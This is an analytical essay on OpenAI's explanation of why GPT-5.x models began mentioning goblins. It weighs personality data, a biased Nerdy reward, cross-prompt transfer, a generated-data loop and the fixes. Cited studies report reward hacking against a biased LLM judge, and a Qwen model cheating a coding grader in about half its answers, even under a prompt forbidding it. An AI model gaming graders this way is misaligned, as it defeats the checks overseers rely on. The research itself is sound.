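A few months after the first check, GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, and this time OpenAI broke it down by personality. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which gave the model a standing instruction called a system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* lists the changes in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI's chart:

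| Personality | Change | Multiple of the earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

### How much the concentration rules out

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its mentions per response were 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 times the average, while those of all other responses were 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 times the average. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

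OpenAI took this as evidence against a broad internet trend, which it would have expected to "spread more evenly". If "goblin" had become popular, users might have written it more often and the model might have repeated it, or the word might have become more common in the training text. Either would tend to raise mentions under every personality. Mentions fell under Efficient and Professional, which also fits a general trend badly.

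The argument counts against a trend that affects every personality equally, but a trend could also combine with the prompt. A prompt that asks for playful language would draw out a word like "goblin" more often than one that asks for efficiency. In the blog post *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, andreea calls OpenAI's reasoning sensible but not enough, because internet culture could have supplied the word and training could have made it frequent. Ace Linguist speculates that the word came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people often call themselves goblins or gremlins. OpenAI reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on text from both sites.

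The gap grew too quickly to be easily explained by possible differences between Nerdy's users and others, such as talking more about fantasy games. Suppose the 66.7% describes GPT-5.4, each personality kept its share of traffic, and mentions outside Nerdy rose by 64% overall, as they did under Default. Then Nerdy's rate under GPT-5.2 would have been only about three times the rate elsewhere (78 × 1.64 / 39.8). For that ratio to reach 78 within months, either Nerdy's users or its prompt must have changed drastically, or the model itself must have changed.

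### Auditing the reward

OpenAI suspected that the goblin habit came from the training that teaches models to follow a personality. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One reward signal favored answers that suited the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because a task about fantasy games might otherwise produce both more goblins and higher scores. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

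OpenAI did not give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits is 21, with the reward favouring the creature words in 16. If the reward had been unrelated to those words, it would have favoured them in 16 or more of the 21 datasets by chance 1.3% of the time. That would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had searched through many signals. With 42 datasets, the chance for a single signal would be below 0.1%. The breakdown by personality had also already pointed to Nerdy, which makes a coincidence less likely.

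The 76.2% doesn't measure how strongly the reward favoured the words, but even a slight preference can have a large effect if training applies it repeatedly. If each update raised the odds of the model mentioning a goblin by 5%, the odds would be 39 times as high after 75 updates.

The audit also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or the style of the answers containing it. Those answers may have been more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again. The result would affect the repair, because if the reward favours a whole style, another word may become popular once goblins are gone.

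A controlled experiment supports the idea that a biased reward can change a model's behaviour. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biased a language-model judge towards certain wording and trained models on its scores. On both datasets tested, the biased score kept rising after a score without that bias had levelled off or begun to fall. Some of the affected models lost little on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, so these benchmarks can fail to reveal the problem.

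### The same rise without the Nerdy prompt

A reward that applied only under the Nerdy prompt would explain the goblins in those answers but not the rise in others. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they had grown by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

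Transfer could look like this if training raised the score of "goblin" across contexts. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and adding a constant c to one token's score multiplies that token's odds by eᶜ in any context. Mentions might then grow from 1% to 4% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.08% without it. Both rates quadruple, but the rise in percentage points is much larger with the prompt.

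A cause that acted in both conditions, such as another reward that favoured colourful metaphors regardless of the prompt, could also make the two rates rise together without any transfer from Nerdy. OpenAI could have tested this by repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, but it reported no such run.

In real traffic, mentions of goblins grew about 40-fold under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but only 1.64-fold under Default, which is far from equal proportions. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Its training comparison may describe another model or only one stage of training, or later training may have reduced the habit in ordinary answers. The 64% rise under Default is also small enough to have had other causes, such as users bringing up goblins more often.

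Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the closest independent test in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on thousands of answers that mentioned goblins. They trained each version with a single system prompt, then tested it with others. The training used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than reinforcement learning.

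When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under the training prompt and 39% under others. When the researchers trained with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher than under others. This is evidence against the habit spreading easily from the Nerdy prompt, at least in small models that learn from examples.

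But earlier training could change the outcome. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over several persona prompts:

| Training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On a model that already had the habit, training under a persona prompt raised goblin mentions under other prompts by about 22 points. ChatGPT also had the habit slightly before GPT-5.4, so OpenAI's account is more plausible than the single-stage result suggests. But ChatGPT's habit was far weaker than the 46% in this experiment, and nobody has shown that a habit that weak is enough to cause the same spread to other prompts.

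Zhao and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning with a different behaviour, training Qwen on coding tasks with a grader that it could cheat. It then cheated in about 50% of answers under the training prompt and in 42% to 55% under three others, one of which forbade cheating. Behaviour that a model learns from rewards under one prompt can therefore spread to others, although a prompt for a Python programmer may be closer to how a model normally behaves than the Nerdy prompt is.

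### Whether generated data completed a loop

OpenAI thinks that reused answers spread the habit further, in five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in the answers that the model generates during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of these answers for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

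The generated answers then contain the word even more often, and the cycle can continue. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

That search showed that the training data contained the words, which the loop requires. But a large dataset will contain some mentions of goblins anyway, in stories and questions about games. OpenAI did not say how many examples it found, what share of them a model had written, or how common the words had been in older data.

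OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions dropped in responses from GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. We would expect a drop even if the underlying model hadn't changed. If Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins at the average rate of all other responses, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. The drop therefore confirms that the setting mattered, but it can't show why the model had become so responsive to it.

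GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the Nerdy setting, so an active Nerdy prompt can't explain the increase. According to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI's explanation, the comparison website Arena confirmed the increase using data from its own traffic. Arena runs the models outside ChatGPT, so the habit wasn't confined to that product.

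A feedback loop through generated data could explain the rise in GPT-5.5, but so could other causes. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the habit, so the Nerdy reward may have acted on the new model directly. GPT-5.5 may also have started from an earlier model that already had the habit. Either would have put goblins into GPT-5.5 even if its fine-tuning data had contained none. We also can't tell whether the habit would have kept growing once the reward was gone, because nothing OpenAI published gives the loop gain.

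*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the habit through OpenAI's API. In one test, each of five GPT models answered a question about fantasy and adventure ten times, and GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin. The piece treats the results as evidence that the habit was not a side effect of training on human preferences, but a later addition links to OpenAI's explanation and concedes that the writer Scott Alexander, who had blamed the training, seemed to be right. Ten answers were far too few to rule out the habit, because one that appears in one answer in 100 will be absent from ten answers 90% of the time. Most of the other tests asked for a single word, which left no room for a metaphor.

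### Experiments that could separate the causes

OpenAI's evidence makes the Nerdy reward a likely contributor, because the concentration, the audit and the training comparison all point to it. The share that came through generated data is much less certain. These comparisons would help:

| Comparison | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The same questions with and without the Nerdy prompt | How much of the concentration comes from the prompt, and how much from its users? |
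| The same training with and without the Nerdy reward | Did the reward cause the rise outside Nerdy? |
| The same fine-tuning with and without creature words in generated answers | How much did the reused answers add? |
| Several rounds of training on each model's own answers, without the reward | Does the habit grow or fade by itself? |

Training a large model several times is expensive, so OpenAI may have had good reason not to run all of these, but smaller models or shorter training runs could have answered some of the questions. Without such results, *The goblins are the paperclips*, a reply on LessWrong, goes too far in calling the episode "the cleanest evidence we have" for the mechanics behind the well-known fear that an AI told to maximise something will find a harmful shortcut.

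In the blog post quoted earlier, andreea lists other gaps. OpenAI gave no absolute rates, confidence intervals or breakdown by type of task, and it did not say whether the reward came from human preferences or from another model. It also never returned to the complaint that started the investigation, which was that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Instead, OpenAI followed the symptom easiest to count. If the same training had made the model more flattering or more casual, a search for creature words would not have revealed it.

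### The fixes

Besides retiring Nerdy, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. Removing the reward should stop training from further encouraging the habit, and filtering should stop reused answers from reinforcing it. However, a filter catches only the words on its list. OpenAI's account has no figures from a model trained after these changes, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

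To limit such transfer, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the model's answers without a system prompt moved away from those of the original model. In the goblin experiment with the helpful-assistant prompt, this cut Qwen's mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56% to 61%. A developer could use the method before knowing which habit will emerge, though the researchers tried it only on small models.

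These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI used Codex's system prompt to tell the model never to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. It had become public on GitHub before OpenAI explained it. The instruction suppresses the mentions without changing the trained model, so a falling count of goblins in Codex would not show that the habit had gone. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can run the same tasks both ways and compare the counts.
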